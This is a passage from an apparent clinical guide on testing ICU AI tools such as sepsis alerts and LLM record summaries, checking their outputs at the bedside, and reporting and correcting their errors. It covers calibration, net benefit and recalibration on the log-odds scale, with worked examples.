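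Accuracy, the share of all patients whom a tool classifies correctly, can be misleading. In the first unit, the tool correctly classified 80 patients with sepsis and 765 without it, out of 1,000, so its accuracy is 84.5%. A tool that never raised an alert would score 90%, because 900 of the patients did not have sepsis.

Miró Catalina, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, compared a commercial chest X-ray tool with radiologists' reports on 278 images from a primary care centre in Catalonia. Averaged over the conditions they could assess, the tool's accuracy was 0.95 and its specificity 0.98, but its sensitivity was only 0.48, so for an average condition it missed about half the cases.

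The tool found pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) in only 4 of the 10 images where the radiologist reported it, yet its accuracy for the condition was 97%. A tool that never reported an effusion would have been right about 268 of the 278 images, or 96%. The tool also marked nodules in 37 images and the radiologist in 3, but none of these matched. In one image, the tool marked the patient's nipples as nodules.

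The tool classified 203 images as normal, and the radiologist classified 144 as normal. Some of the difference may come from conditions that the developers never trained the tool to find. Some of the tool's apparent misses may also be the radiologist's errors, because the study treated a single report as the correct answer. The patients were outpatients, so an ICU would have to run its own test.

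### How many patients are enough

The sensitivity of 80% in the example rests on only 100 septic patients. Its 95% confidence interval, the usual margin of error, runs from 72% to 88%. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give formulas for working out in advance how many patients a test needs. For sensitivity, the number is

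N = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (SE² × prevalence)

where SE, the standard error, is the width of the interval the team wants divided by 3.92. They suggest a width of ten percentage points or less. That would take about 2,460 admissions in the first unit and about 8,200 in the cardiac surgery unit, where septic patients are rarer. In the first unit, the PPV would need about 1,670 admissions and the specificity only about 220.

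A common rule of thumb is to use at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider this only a starting point. The example unit barely reaches these numbers after a year. A small unit can pool its results with those of similar units, or accept a wide margin of error and report it.

Reading 1,000 charts twice is a lot of work, but reading only the flagged patients' charts would leave the missed cases uncounted. This would give the PPV but not the sensitivity. A compromise is to read all 215 flagged charts and a random sample of the other 785. A sample of 200 would contain about five of the 20 missed patients. Scaling up from five gives the right total on average, but the margin of error would run from about 6 to 45 missed patients, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 64% to 93%. A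 statistician should therefore choose the sample size.

Informal checks are even weaker evidence. Suppose a physician compares 30 AI-written record summaries with the charts and finds no errors. A tool with a true error rate of 9.5% would still have about a 5% chance (0.905³⁰) of producing 30 correct summaries in a row, so this check cannot rule out an error rate of nearly one in ten. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases gives a quick estimate of the upper limit on the error rate, so lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 error-free cases.

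### Calibration

Because the tool shows a percentage, the unit should check whether the percentages are right. The simplest way is to add up the predicted risks and compare the total with the number of events. Among the first 200 patients in the example, the average predicted risk was 20%, so the expected number of sepsis cases was 40, but there were 20. The ratio of observed to expected events is 0.5, which means the tool overstates the risk by a factor of two.

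Chance is a very unlikely explanation with 200 patients. If the unit had stopped after 20 patients, with four cases expected and two observed, the ratio would have been the same. But even with a perfectly calibrated tool, the unit would see two or fewer cases about one time in five.

The AUROC cannot reveal this fault, because it depends only on how the tool ranks patients. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of dividing every predicted risk by ten. The AUROC would stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that it was 4% and might decline a biopsy he needs. In the ICU example, if the tool doubles every risk, an alert set at a displayed 10% will go off at a true risk of about 5%, and physicians will examine patients they had agreed to leave alone. A statistician can often correct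 this by recalibrating the tool.

Errors at different levels of risk can also cancel out in the average. The Philadelphia model overestimated high risks and underestimated low ones. Tweedy and colleagues consider this acceptable because their tool only has to trigger alerts at a threshold chosen for its sensitivity and the number of alerts it produces. These errors would matter more if physicians saw the predicted risk as a percentage and used it in decisions.

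A calibration plot shows such errors by comparing predicted and observed risks across the whole range, but it needs a lot of data. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 small studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk on the curves ranged from about 0 to 30%. The usual minimum for a curve is 200 patients with the event and 200 without, which the example unit would need two years to collect.

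### Subgroups

An ICU might test the tool separately on ventilated patients, patients on dialysis, those recovering from surgery, and different age and ethnic groups. It should choose the groups before running the test, because anyone who compares enough groups afterwards will find a difference by chance.

Subgroups quickly become small. If 20 of the 100 septic patients in the example had come from surgery and the tool had flagged 16 of them, its sensitivity would again be 80%, but with a margin of error from 58% to 92%.

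In Philadelphia the model caught 83% of events in white patients and 57% in Black patients. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and Tweedy and colleagues describe the model as fair across groups, but they also say the numbers are too small for a firm conclusion. Their caution is the better guide, because the margin of error for Black patients runs from 33% to 81%. The model could work about equally well for everyone, or it could miss most events in Black patients. A unit with this result should collect more cases before it calls the tool fair.

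Grouping the results by time since admission is also useful. The events that the Philadelphia model missed occurred a median of about 25 hours after admission, compared with 151 hours for those it caught. Staff would have had to rely more on their own judgement during a patient's first day.

### Alerts per shift

The example tool produces 215 alerts a year, or about one every three or four twelve-hour shifts, which most units could manage. A tool that recalculates the risk all day can flag the same patient repeatedly, so its alerts may far outnumber the patients it flags.

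The Philadelphia team muted the model for 12 hours after each alert. Even so, only 4% of alerts were followed by an event within the time window, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The average was 0.21 alerts per patient per day. This is an average over admissions, in which a stay of two days counts as much as one of two months, so multiplying it by the number of occupied beds does not reliably give the number of alerts per day. The only reliable way to find the number of alerts per shift is to count them, including those on the worst shift. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, alerts were most frequent just after admission, so a night with many new patients would bring many more alerts than average.

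Muting alerts can make a tool perform worse. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for the second Epic model, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alerts muted later ones that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. The unit should therefore test the tool with the muting rule it plans to use.

A high AUROC does not guarantee a manageable number of alerts. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* compares several models in simulated continuous use. With the model that had the highest AUROC (0.961), staff would have had to assess between 18 and 564 patients for each true case, depending on the setting. With another model, which had an AUROC of 0.924, they would have had to assess about two.

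### Net benefit

Whether 80 correct alerts are worth 135 false ones depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Decision curve analysis puts both on one scale. Vickers and colleagues give the formula:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

The weight w is the threshold divided by one minus the threshold. At the unit's threshold of 10%, w is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, because the intensivists agreed to accept nine false alarms for each septic patient found. For the example, the calculation is

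0.80 × 0.10 − 0.15 × 0.90 × 1/9 = 0.080 − 0.015 = 0.065

The result is measured in true positives per patient, so the tool is as useful as one that finds 65 septic patients in every 1,000 with no false alarms. The tool is better than examining nobody, which has a net benefit of 0, or examining everybody, which here also gives 0 (0.10 − 0.90 × 1/9).

In the cardiac surgery unit, the net benefit at the same threshold is only 0.008. If the physicians there would accept no more than four false alarms for each true one, the threshold becomes 20%, w becomes one quarter, and the net benefit falls to −0.012, so they would do better without the alert. They can check this more quickly by comparing the alert's PPV with the threshold, because an alert is better than examining nobody only if its PPV is higher. A PPV of 14% is high enough at a threshold of 10% but not at 20%.

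A decision curve plots a tool's net benefit over a range of thresholds, next to lines for examining every patient and examining none. A tool is worth considering if its curve is the highest across the thresholds that the unit's clinicians find reasonable. The curve usually leaves out the time and effort of running the tool. Comparing the tool with examining everybody or nobody is also a little artificial in intensive care, where staff already examine the patients who worry them. To make the comparison more realistic, the unit can record which patients its clinicians suspect of having sepsis during the silent run and calculate the net benefit of those suspicions in the same way.

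### Adopting, adjusting or refusing the tool

In the first unit, the alert has a clear net benefit and a manageable number of false alarms, but its percentages are twice as high as they should be. The sensible choice is to recalibrate the tool or show the alert without the percentage. In the cardiac surgery unit, the tool is worth at most eight extra cases per 1,000 patients before counting staff time, so refusing it would be reasonable.

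A unit can also change how alerts reach staff. Tweedy and colleagues concede that a PPV of 4% may be too low for alerts that always interrupt staff. They suggest showing lower risks on a display or discussing them at the huddle, and sending active notifications only for the highest-risk patients.

The unit needs to test the tool again on new patients after any change to the model or its threshold. A threshold chosen because it worked well on last year's admissions will probably do somewhat worse on next year's. Kwong and colleagues corrected the image files, retrained their model and then ran a second silent trial on new patients, in which the AUROC was 0.91.

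## Judging whether an output fits the patient in front of you

A tool that does well in local testing will still be wrong about some patients. In the example unit, 135 of the 215 patients who set off an alert did not have sepsis, and 20 patients with sepsis set off no alert. A physician has to recognise these errors at the bedside, usually within minutes.

### How ICU staff already question their data

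Intensive care staff have always had to decide which numbers to believe. Barry and colleagues spent 25 hours over three days in November 2023 in a large academic hospital's cardiothoracic ICU, which treats patients recovering from heart and lung surgery. They interviewed seven nurses, four physicians and three physician assistants or nurse practitioners.

Nurses there often check a worrying value themselves before telling a physician, so that fewer false alarms reach the team. One nurse estimated that 85% of alarms were false and felt ethically obliged to check every one. Staff also knew that charting falls behind on busy shifts, and one surgeon noted that the recorded vital signs may be hours old.

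They had judged the sepsis tool in their record system the same way. Two nurses thought it confused sepsis with cardiogenic shock (when the heart pumps too little blood), which was common on their unit. Another interviewee had worked in places where sepsis alerts arrived about four hours late, when the patient might already be better.

Barry and colleagues' study is small and records what staff said they did. It did not measure how often staff caught wrong data, or whether they were right about the sepsis tool. Some answers also suggest that people who are good at spotting bad data may still dismiss a correct warning because they did not expect it. Interviewees said that predictions contradicting their clinical judgement would reduce their trust, and those who named a threshold wanted alerts only at 75% confidence or more. If that means the share of alerts that are correct, neither version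 of the Epic model comes close to 75%.

### Why an output can be wrong for one patient

The simplest reason an output doesn't fit the patient is a false input. In January 2026, a hospital laboratory in Osijek, Croatia, measured a magnesium of 21.5 mmol/L in a 57-year-old woman in intensive care. The upper limit of normal is about 1, and the laboratory considered the result incompatible with life, yet her reflexes and breathing were unaffected. *Spurious life-threatening hypermagnesemia caused by a preanalytical error* (Rolić, Pavlić and Sarić, 2026) reports that staff had drawn the blood through a line that was still delivering magnesium in a glucose solution. The sample's sodium and chloride were very low because the infusion had diluted it, and its glucose was about ten times normal. A new sample gave a magnesium of 0.98. The clues to the error were that she was far too well for a magnesium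 of 21.5 and that hardly any disease would produce those results together.

Milder contamination is harder to spot. In *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*, Maucione, McLamb and colleagues (2026) applied detection models to a year of results from two US centres. They could assess only blood counts that had another count within 48 hours on either side, and the models classed about 2% of these as diluted. The laboratories had reported all of the diluted samples without comment. A typical diluted sample was about 14% infusion fluid, enough to lower a measured haemoglobin from 8.0 to 6.9 g/dL, just below the usual threshold for a transfusion. Under the study's rules, 6% to 9% of the transfusions it could assess were potentially unnecessary.

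Diluting a blood sample lowers the haemoglobin, platelet and white cell values by about the same proportion, and they recover in the next sample. At first the physician sees only the fall, and a patient who has bled and then received fluids can show the same pattern. A repeat sample from another site is the way to tell the two apart.

A mislabelled sample puts another patient's results in the record. Values that normally change slowly, such as average red cell size, may then jump. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* describes software that looks for unusual combinations of results, even when each value is within its limits.

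A wrong weight can make an output wrong without appearing in it. Suppose a nurse enters an 80 kg patient's weight in pounds, so the record shows 176 kg. He passes 60 mL of urine an hour, which is a healthy 0.75 mL per kilogram. The tool calculates 0.34, below the 0.5 that counts towards a diagnosis of acute kidney injury, and after some hours it raises an alert. A physician could spot the error because his urine bag is filling normally and his recorded weight has more than doubled since his last admission.

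Missing and old inputs also cause errors, because a tool has to use some value when it has no current result. eCARTv5, an early warning score for hospital wards, carries the latest blood gas and lactate results forward for up to 24 hours, according to *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. An intensivist called to a ward at nine in the evening may therefore see a low score based on a normal lactate from that morning. A score that stays flat while the patient visibly changes suggests old data, and the time stamps on the inputs will show whether that is the case.

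Sometimes every input is correct, but the patient belongs to a group that the training data barely covered. Physicians then have to recognise the problem from the patient's situation, because none of the numbers look wrong. One example is a patient on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine pumps blood through an artificial lung outside the body. *Development and internal validation of an interpretable machine learning model* notes that contact with the circuit can itself trigger inflammation and clotting. The circuit also usually controls the patient's temperature. A sepsis tool trained on other patients could therefore mistake the inflammation for infection, or miss an infection because there is no fever.

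Pregnancy changes what is normal. Creatinine falls, so a level of 90 µmol/L, unremarkable in most adults, may mean kidney injury. A pregnant woman can also lose a lot of blood before her blood pressure drops, according to *Advances and Challenges in Obstetric Intensive Care Medicine*, which recommends watching trends more than single values. After birth, normal recovery can look like sepsis, and *Diagnostic Performance and Limitations of Routine Vital Signs and Early Warning Scores* warns that real sepsis may begin with few abnormal signs.

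Published tests may not help with such patients. Dutta and colleagues included 1,397 obstetric admissions in their evaluation, but only one of these patients had sepsis under two of their three definitions, and none did under the third. The AUROC for this group was 0.80 by one definition and 0.04 by another, but neither figure is useful to a physician because each depends on a single case.

Patients who have been in the ICU for weeks also differ from most patients in the training data. *Machine Learning Model for Sepsis Prediction in Prolonged and Chronic Critical Illness* presents what appears to be the first sepsis model designed for them. Rare diseases pose a similar problem. Haemophagocytic lymphohistiocytosis, an uncontrolled immune reaction, causes fever and organ failure that can look just like sepsis, but antibiotics alone do not stop the reaction.

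Treatment can hide the signal that a tool depends on. A patient who is bleeding internally would normally have a fast pulse, but a beta-blocker, which slows the heart, may hold it at 75 beats per minute. Continuous dialysis cools the blood and can hide a fever. Treatment can also imitate disease. An adrenaline infusion, for example, can raise lactate even when the tissues have enough oxygen. Physicians can detect these effects by looking for a mismatch between the signs that treatment affects and those it does not, such as a normal pulse in a patient whose skin is cold and whose urine output is falling.

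When a patient is on vasopressors, the dose can be more informative than the blood pressure. A mean pressure of 68 mmHg is much more worrying if the noradrenaline dose has doubled since midnight, so the physician needs to know whether the tool takes the dose into account.

Some measurements are biased for certain patients. Skin pigment affects how much of a pulse oximeter's light comes through, and the reading tends to be too high in people with darker skin. The oximeter may show 94% when an arterial sample gives 87%, and a tool that relies on it will rate the lungs as healthier than they are. Repeating the reading does not help, because the error is likely to recur. Physicians can recognise the error by a persistent gap between the oximeter and arterial samples, so it is easiest to miss in patients without a recent arterial sample.

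With dataset shift, the patient may be ordinary but the hospital has changed. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, list changes in documentation, clinical practice, patient mix and monitoring technology as causes. For example, a laboratory may start reporting troponin, a marker of heart damage, in ng/L instead of ng/mL, which makes the number a thousand times larger for the same blood sample. Physicians can rarely detect such a change from a single patient, and are more likely to notice it when they compare notes and find several similar errors that began around the same date.

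LLMs can also invent findings or leave them out. Suppose a patient once had heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a dangerous reaction in which the anticoagulant heparin lowers the platelet count and causes clots. An LLM summary might state that he has tolerated heparin before, although no note supports this. The physician can catch this error by looking for the statement's source in the record. If the summary leaves the reaction out, she has no statement to check and may prescribe heparin again.

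Physicians can best guard against omissions by knowing in advance what a safe summary must contain, such as drug reactions, anticoagulants, recent procedures, positive cultures and any limits on treatment, and by checking those items in the record itself. Asking the model to rate its confidence does not help much. Réa-Neto and Vieira (2026) warn in *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* that LLMs' statements of confidence are not reliably calibrated.

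### How far an alert should change a physician's mind

Even when nothing has gone wrong with the inputs, an alert is only one piece of evidence. How much it should change a physician's mind depends on what she thought before she saw it. The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that the patient does not:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

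The likelihood ratio for an alert is sensitivity / (1 − specificity). The example tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, so this ratio is 0.80/0.15, or 5.3. The likelihood ratio for no alert is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, which is 0.20/0.85, or 0.24.

| Suspicion before | Output | Odds before | Odds after | Suspicion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Alert | 0.053 | 0.28 | 22% |
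| 60% | No alert | 1.5 | 0.35 | 26% |

Counting patients gives the same answer. Among 1,000 patients with a 5% risk, 50 have sepsis and the tool flags 40 of them. It also flags about 143 of the other 950, so 40 of 183 alerts, or 22%, are correct. The tool's overall PPV of 37% applies to a patient with the unit's average risk of 10%, but this patient looked healthier than average.

An alert raises the 5% patient's probability of sepsis above the unit's 10% threshold for an examination, although sepsis remains unlikely. The 60% patient's probability stays well above the threshold even without an alert, so a physician who skipped the examination because there was no alert would be making a serious mistake.

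Physicians may be more inclined to agree with a tool when it raises no alert than when it raises one. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), radiologists looking for clots in the lungs agreed with 97% of an AI tool's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. Some of that gap is reasonable, since negative results are more often correct when a condition is uncommon.

All these calculations assume that the tool adds new evidence. More exactly, they assume that among patients with sepsis, those who already worried the physician are no more likely to set off the alert than the rest, and likewise among patients without sepsis. This is often untrue, because the tool and the physician use much of the same data.

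Suppose a physician sees a heart rate of 125 and a lactate of 3.5 mmol/L and raises her estimate of sepsis from 10% to 40%. The tool then gives an alert, and the formula raises her estimate to 78%. But if those two values alone triggered the alert, the tool would have given it for every patient who had them, with or without sepsis. The alert therefore adds no information. Her estimate should stay at 40%, because raising it to 78% would count the heart rate and the lactate twice.

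In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) measure this overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. If a tool uses eight equally informative findings and the physician has already weighed six of them, the overlap is 75%. In their example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a physician and an AI tool each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one raises the probability of disease to 6.5%. If both flag the patient on independent evidence, the probability rises to 83%, but if both have looked at the same X-ray, the second flag adds very little.

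There is some evidence that physicians make this mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found in 2023 that radiologists neglected the overlap between their own information and the AI's predictions, according to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026). The radiologists also gave the predictions too little weight, which can have the opposite effect, so we can't assume that physicians always overreact to an alert.

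The same reasoning applies when the tool gives no alert. If a physician's 60% suspicion is based on the vital signs and laboratory results that the tool used, the absence of an alert should lower it by much less than the formula suggests. If the suspicion is based on something outside the record, such as mottled skin or a foul-smelling wound, the absence of an alert is closer to new evidence, but only if the tool's sensitivity holds for this kind of patient. If its sensitivity were only 40% in patients on beta-blockers, for example, the absence of an alert would lower the suspicion from 60% to 51%.

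### Surprising outputs that turn out to be right

A physician's surprise is weak evidence that an output is wrong. When the second Epic model correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so before clinicians had ordered an antibiotic, a lactate or a culture, with a median lead of 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. Many of its correct alerts must therefore have surprised someone. Most of its alerts are false, so it is still sensible for a physician to doubt a surprising one, as long as they then check it.

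The best check is to measure again in a different way. A false finding tends to disappear or to have no other evidence supporting it. The magnesium was normal in the second sample, and in the patient with the tremor that Ul Haiy and colleagues describe, the sharp spikes of normal heartbeats were still visible within the apparent arrhythmia. When a warning is correct, evidence that the tool did not use tends to support it, such as a counted breathing rate of 26 a minute or a fingertip that is slow to regain its colour after being pressed.

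It also helps to test the reason for rejecting an output, because physicians can explain away almost any number. A good explanation makes a prediction that they can check. If infusion fluid had contaminated the magnesium sample, its glucose should also have been high. The laboratory in Osijek measured the glucose, and it was high. "The tool is always wrong about our patients" is a poor reason to ignore an alert because it predicts nothing about this patient.

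A colleague's agreement is less reassuring than it feels, because someone looking at the same screen can be misled by the same false value. Réa-Neto and Vieira make the same point about LLMs, which often work from the same incomplete information as the physician. They also acknowledge that fitting the known physiology does not prove an output correct. When no check settles the question, the physician should decide when to look again and what change would justify treatment.

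### A routine for the bedside

Réa-Neto and Vieira propose nine principles for using AI at the bedside, but nobody has yet shown that they improve patients' outcomes. The routine below draws on these principles and is short enough to practise in simulation. No unit could go through it for every alert, so it makes most sense for outputs that could change care and either conflict with the physician's view or support a risky treatment.

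Consider a man four days after bowel surgery who is taking a beta-blocker and receiving noradrenaline and continuous dialysis. He has become confused, but a sepsis tool that updates its score all day has not raised an alert.

1. Record an impression before looking at the output. One line is enough: "Probable abdominal sepsis, about 60%, because of new confusion and mottled skin." Without it, the physician cannot tell later whether the tool changed her mind. Réa-Neto and Vieira also cite laboratory evidence that making people think before they accept a suggestion reduces overreliance.

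2. Read the whole output. The physician needs to know what the tool predicts, over what period, and when it last calculated the score. In this case, it predicts sepsis within two days and updated the score ten minutes ago.

3. Name the disagreement in one sentence. "The tool puts him at low risk, and I think he is probably septic." This gives the team something definite to explain, and it may show that there is no real conflict, for example if the tool predicts death and the physician is thinking about infection.

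4. Trace the disagreement to the source data. The patient's pulse is 78, but he is taking a beta-blocker. His temperature is 36.4 °C, but he is on dialysis. His blood pressure is normal on twice last night's dose of noradrenaline, and his latest white cell count is 15 hours old. None of the reassuring inputs is good evidence that he is well.

5. Act, wait for a test, or call a senior colleague. The physician should act if delay is likely to do more harm than unnecessary treatment. Here she takes cultures, starts antibiotics and calls the surgeon. Waiting is reasonable if the patient is stable and a test can give an answer in time, as it was for the woman with the high magnesium. A senior colleague should hear about it if the disagreement remains after step 4, or if the treatment would be hard to reverse. The physician then records the disagreement and her reasons in the notes.

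Step 4 takes the most knowledge, and a trainee may want a list of places to look.

| Suspected fault | Quick check | If doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| False input | Look at the patient and the raw trace; ask how staff took the sample | Repeat the measurement by another route |
| Missing or old input | Read the time stamps | Measure the value now |
| Patient unlike the training patients | Ask whether the developers included such patients | Rely on examination and specialist advice |
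| Effect of treatment | Read the drug chart and the machine settings | Use a sign that the treatment does not affect |
| Biased measurement | Compare the oximeter with the last arterial sample | Take a new arterial sample |
| Dataset shift | Ask colleagues about similar errors and recent changes | Ask the team that maintains the tool |
| LLM invention or omission | Find the source of each statement that matters; check the essential items in the record | Call the clinician who wrote the original note |

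The routine is also useful when the tool's output matches the physician's judgement. Réa-Neto and Vieira describe a 74-year-old woman on a ventilator whose oxygen level suddenly becomes hard to maintain. The team suspects a clot in the lungs and asks an LLM what else could explain the change. The LLM suggests air or tumour fragments in the lung's vessels, and the team looks for evidence of either but finds none. The physicians go ahead with anticoagulation but note in the record that the LLM's agreement was not independent confirmation. This case is fairly easy because the LLM's suggestions did not change the plan. Trainees also need practice with cases in which the output contradicts a diagnosis the team is already treating.

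### When there is no time for the full routine

In a cardiac arrest or a sudden collapse, nobody should stop to write down a probability. *Arrhythmia versus Artefact* (Purkayastha, 2025) describes an 80-year-old man who turned grey and clammy in an emergency department. The defibrillator screen showed a regular, sharply defined pattern, and the physicians could not tell whether it was a dangerous rhythm or the result of movement. His pulse was feeble and they could not record a blood pressure, so they treated the pattern as an arrhythmia and gave him a shock. The trace changed immediately. The woman with the tremor was stable, so there was time to record a full ECG first.

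Two parts of the routine are worth keeping even in an emergency. The first is to look at the patient and check at least one sign that does not come from the tool, such as a pulse felt by hand. The second is to ask whether acting on a false output would be worse than ignoring a true one. An LLM summary is of little use in an emergency because nobody has time to verify it, so information about drug allergies should come from the record itself or from someone who knows the patient.

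The team can trace the source data once the patient is stable, ideally before the shift ends. In Osijek, staff took longer to discover the false magnesium result because the outgoing shift had not passed on all the information about the infusion.

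## Reporting errors and turning them into corrections

Suppose the example ICU recalibrates its sepsis tool and switches it on. Some months later, a 66-year-old man with long-standing kidney disease arrives after an operation on a leg artery. Six hours after admission, the tool puts his risk of sepsis over the next two days at 40% and raises an alert. A physician examines him and finds no sign of infection. His creatinine is 310 µmol/L, but it was the same last year. She takes no cultures, dismisses the alert, and selects "override: disagree" as the reason in the record system. He leaves the ICU two days later without having developed sepsis.

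Deliberato, Tachinardi and Mendonça (2026), in *Why do intensive care units in countries without board-certified clinical informatics specialists*, use a similar example, a sepsis model that alerts too often in patients with chronic kidney disease. They expect a clinician trained in informatics to find and correct this fault before staff abandon the tool. That clinician will need much more information than the physician's click provides.

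### What an error report should contain

An override logged only as "disagree" is almost useless to a developer because it doesn't identify what went wrong. The creatinine result might have belonged to another patient, the threshold might be too low, the model might handle chronic kidney disease badly, or the physician might have been wrong. Counting overrides doesn't help much either, since the number can rise because the tool has got worse or because staff are tired of it.

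A useful report on this patient would look like this:

| Item | Entry | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Score at 14:10, reviewed at 14:25 | To find the score and the data available at that moment |
| Inputs the tool used | Creatinine 310 µmol/L and lactate 1.4 mmol/L, both from 09:40; pulse 88; no earlier creatinine | To look for false, missing or old values |
| Output | 40% risk of sepsis within two days; alert | To confirm what the physician saw |
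| Reason for doubt | Creatinine at his usual level; no sign of infection | To suggest where to look first |
| Action | Examination; no cultures or antibiotics | To judge whether treatment changed the outcome |
| What proved true | No sepsis after two days | To decide whether the output was wrong |
| Software version | Model 2.3, local recalibration, threshold 10% | To reproduce the score |

The inputs are the easiest part of an error report to lose. Late entries and corrected laboratory results change the patient's record, so a developer who opens it a week later may find values that the tool never received. The software should therefore save a copy of its inputs with every score. If it also records the time, output and version, the physician only has to add her reason and what she did.

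Someone also has to return to the report two days later and record the outcome. Until then, the report shows only that the physician disagreed with the tool, and some surprising alerts turn out to be right.

A report about an LLM summary should include the exact text, the instruction that produced it, the notes the model drew on, and the model's name and date. The error may be impossible to reproduce later, because vendors can replace the model behind a chatbot and the same instruction can produce different text each time.

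### Where reports go

The simplest way to report errors is a unit log, which can be a short form that one named person reads every week. It helps staff spot patterns, such as repeated false alerts in patients with kidney disease. Its weakness is that a single unit sees few patients of any one kind.

Even simple logs are far from universal. Becker, Kotter and colleagues (2022), in *Current practical experience with artificial intelligence in clinical radiology*, surveyed European radiologists, 185 of whom used AI for diagnosis. Of these, 82 said they recorded disagreements with the software, and 56 said they regularly checked its accuracy against the final diagnosis. Only 2.5% of the radiologists invited replied, and about half of those with AI experience worked in academic departments, so ordinary hospitals probably do less.

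Hospitals also have safety reporting systems, in which staff describe events that harmed a patient or nearly did. These suit a serious failure, such as a delayed antibiotic after a falsely low score, better than a false alert that wasted ten minutes, which few people will bother to report. Staff may also file the late antibiotic as a medication problem and mention the score only in the free text, if at all. A tick box for "software output involved" would make such reports easier to find.

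The vendor can change the model and may receive similar reports from other hospitals. But Feng and colleagues point out that a vendor responsible for monitoring its own product has a conflict of interest. The hospital should keep its own copy of every report, and its contract should set a deadline for the vendor's replies. The hospital and vendor also need to agree on a lawful way to send patient data.

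Regulators mainly hear about serious harm. If a device may have caused a death, US hospitals must report it to both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, but reporting a malfunction that hurt nobody is voluntary. This system works better for pumps than for algorithms. A pump that stops is clearly faulty, but a sepsis tool produces false alerts even when it works as designed, and a patient who dies after a missed alert was already ill, so staff may not suspect the tool.

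Feng and colleagues want an independent body to monitor algorithms nationally, perhaps by adapting the FDA's Sentinel system for drug safety. Hospitals would share their performance data, and the regulator could suspend a tool that was deteriorating at several sites.

### Finding the cause

One false alert is weak evidence of a fault. Even if a sepsis model is perfectly calibrated, six in ten patients with a score of 40% will not develop sepsis. Feng and colleagues borrow a distinction from industrial quality control between common-cause variation, the errors expected from a working system, and special-cause variation, the errors that occur because something has changed. For example, a manufacturer might specify that a blood pressure forecast will be within 5 mmHg of the true value 95% of the time. One forecast in twenty can then miss by more than 5 mmHg even when the system is working as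 specified.

The person who reads the log therefore has to check whether errors are more frequent than expected from the silent run, and whether they have something in common. Feng and colleagues suggest drawing a fishbone diagram, with the drop in performance at the head and possible causes along the branches. For a bedside tool, five causes account for most such drops.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Remedy |
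|---|---|---|
| Bad input | Errors share a device, a laboratory or a data field | Repair the data feed |
| Bad threshold | The percentages are right, but there are too many alerts or too many missed cases | Change the threshold |
| Poor calibration | Risks are too high or too low across the unit | Recalibrate |
| Missing patient group | Errors cluster in one kind of patient | Adjust or retrain the model with data from that group; warn staff meanwhile |
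| Misuse | Staff use the score for something it does not predict | Change the training or the display |

Checking the inputs before retraining a model makes sense, because a model retrained on data from a broken feed will fit the fault and make new errors once the feed is repaired.

In the kidney patient's case, the inputs were correct and the physician used the score as intended. The log contained three similar reports, so the team went back to the silent run, which had included 100 patients with chronic kidney disease. After the unit's recalibration, the tool gave these patients an average predicted risk of 20%, but only 10 developed sepsis. Among the other 900 patients, it predicted about 80 cases and 90 occurred. The two errors offset each other, so the unit's predicted total was correct, which had hidden the problem. The model probably treats a high creatinine as a sign of new organ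 failure and has no earlier value to compare it with.

### Recalibrating the score

Statisticians usually recalibrate on the scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. For the patients with kidney disease, the shift is the difference between the log-odds of the observed and the predicted risk:

ln(0.10/0.90) − ln(0.20/0.80) = −2.20 − (−1.39) = −0.81

The team adds this shift to the log-odds of each such patient's score. For the man with a score of 40%, this gives

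ln(0.40/0.60) − 0.81 = −0.41 − 0.81 = −1.22

and converting back gives a risk of 1/(1 + e^1.22), or about 23%. Halving his score would have given 20%. Working with log-odds keeps every corrected risk between 0 and 100%, which simple multiplication does not if the correction is upwards.

This calculation is exact only if all 100 patients had scores of about 20%. If half had scores of 5% and half 35%, the same shift would lower the average to 10.8% instead of 10%, so a statistician would use software to find the slightly larger shift needed. The small number of cases matters more, because with 10 cases in 100 patients the true rate could plausibly be from about 5.5% to 17%, which puts the man's corrected risk between 13% and 36%.

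His corrected score is still above the unit's threshold of 10%, so he would still trigger an alert. The correction removes alerts only for patients with kidney disease whose old scores were between 10% and 20%. Staff should know this before the change, or they may conclude that reporting the error achieved nothing.

The Philadelphia model overestimated high risks and underestimated low ones. A single shift cannot correct this kind of error, so statisticians also multiply the old log-odds by a number below one, which pulls extreme scores towards the middle. Feng and colleagues call an adjustment a "revision" when it brings in another variable, such as kidney disease.

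### Retraining or withdrawing the tool

Retraining can correct faults that recalibration cannot, such as a wrong ranking of patients. For example, it could teach the sepsis model to compare a patient's creatinine with earlier values. But retraining needs far more data than recalibration, and a model retrained on a small dataset may fit chance patterns. Feng and colleagues note that simple updates are often highly effective in medicine, where data accumulate slowly. They also describe "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model retrained only on recent data loses what it had learned from older data. If all the old data are included, however, the model may adapt too little to a real change.

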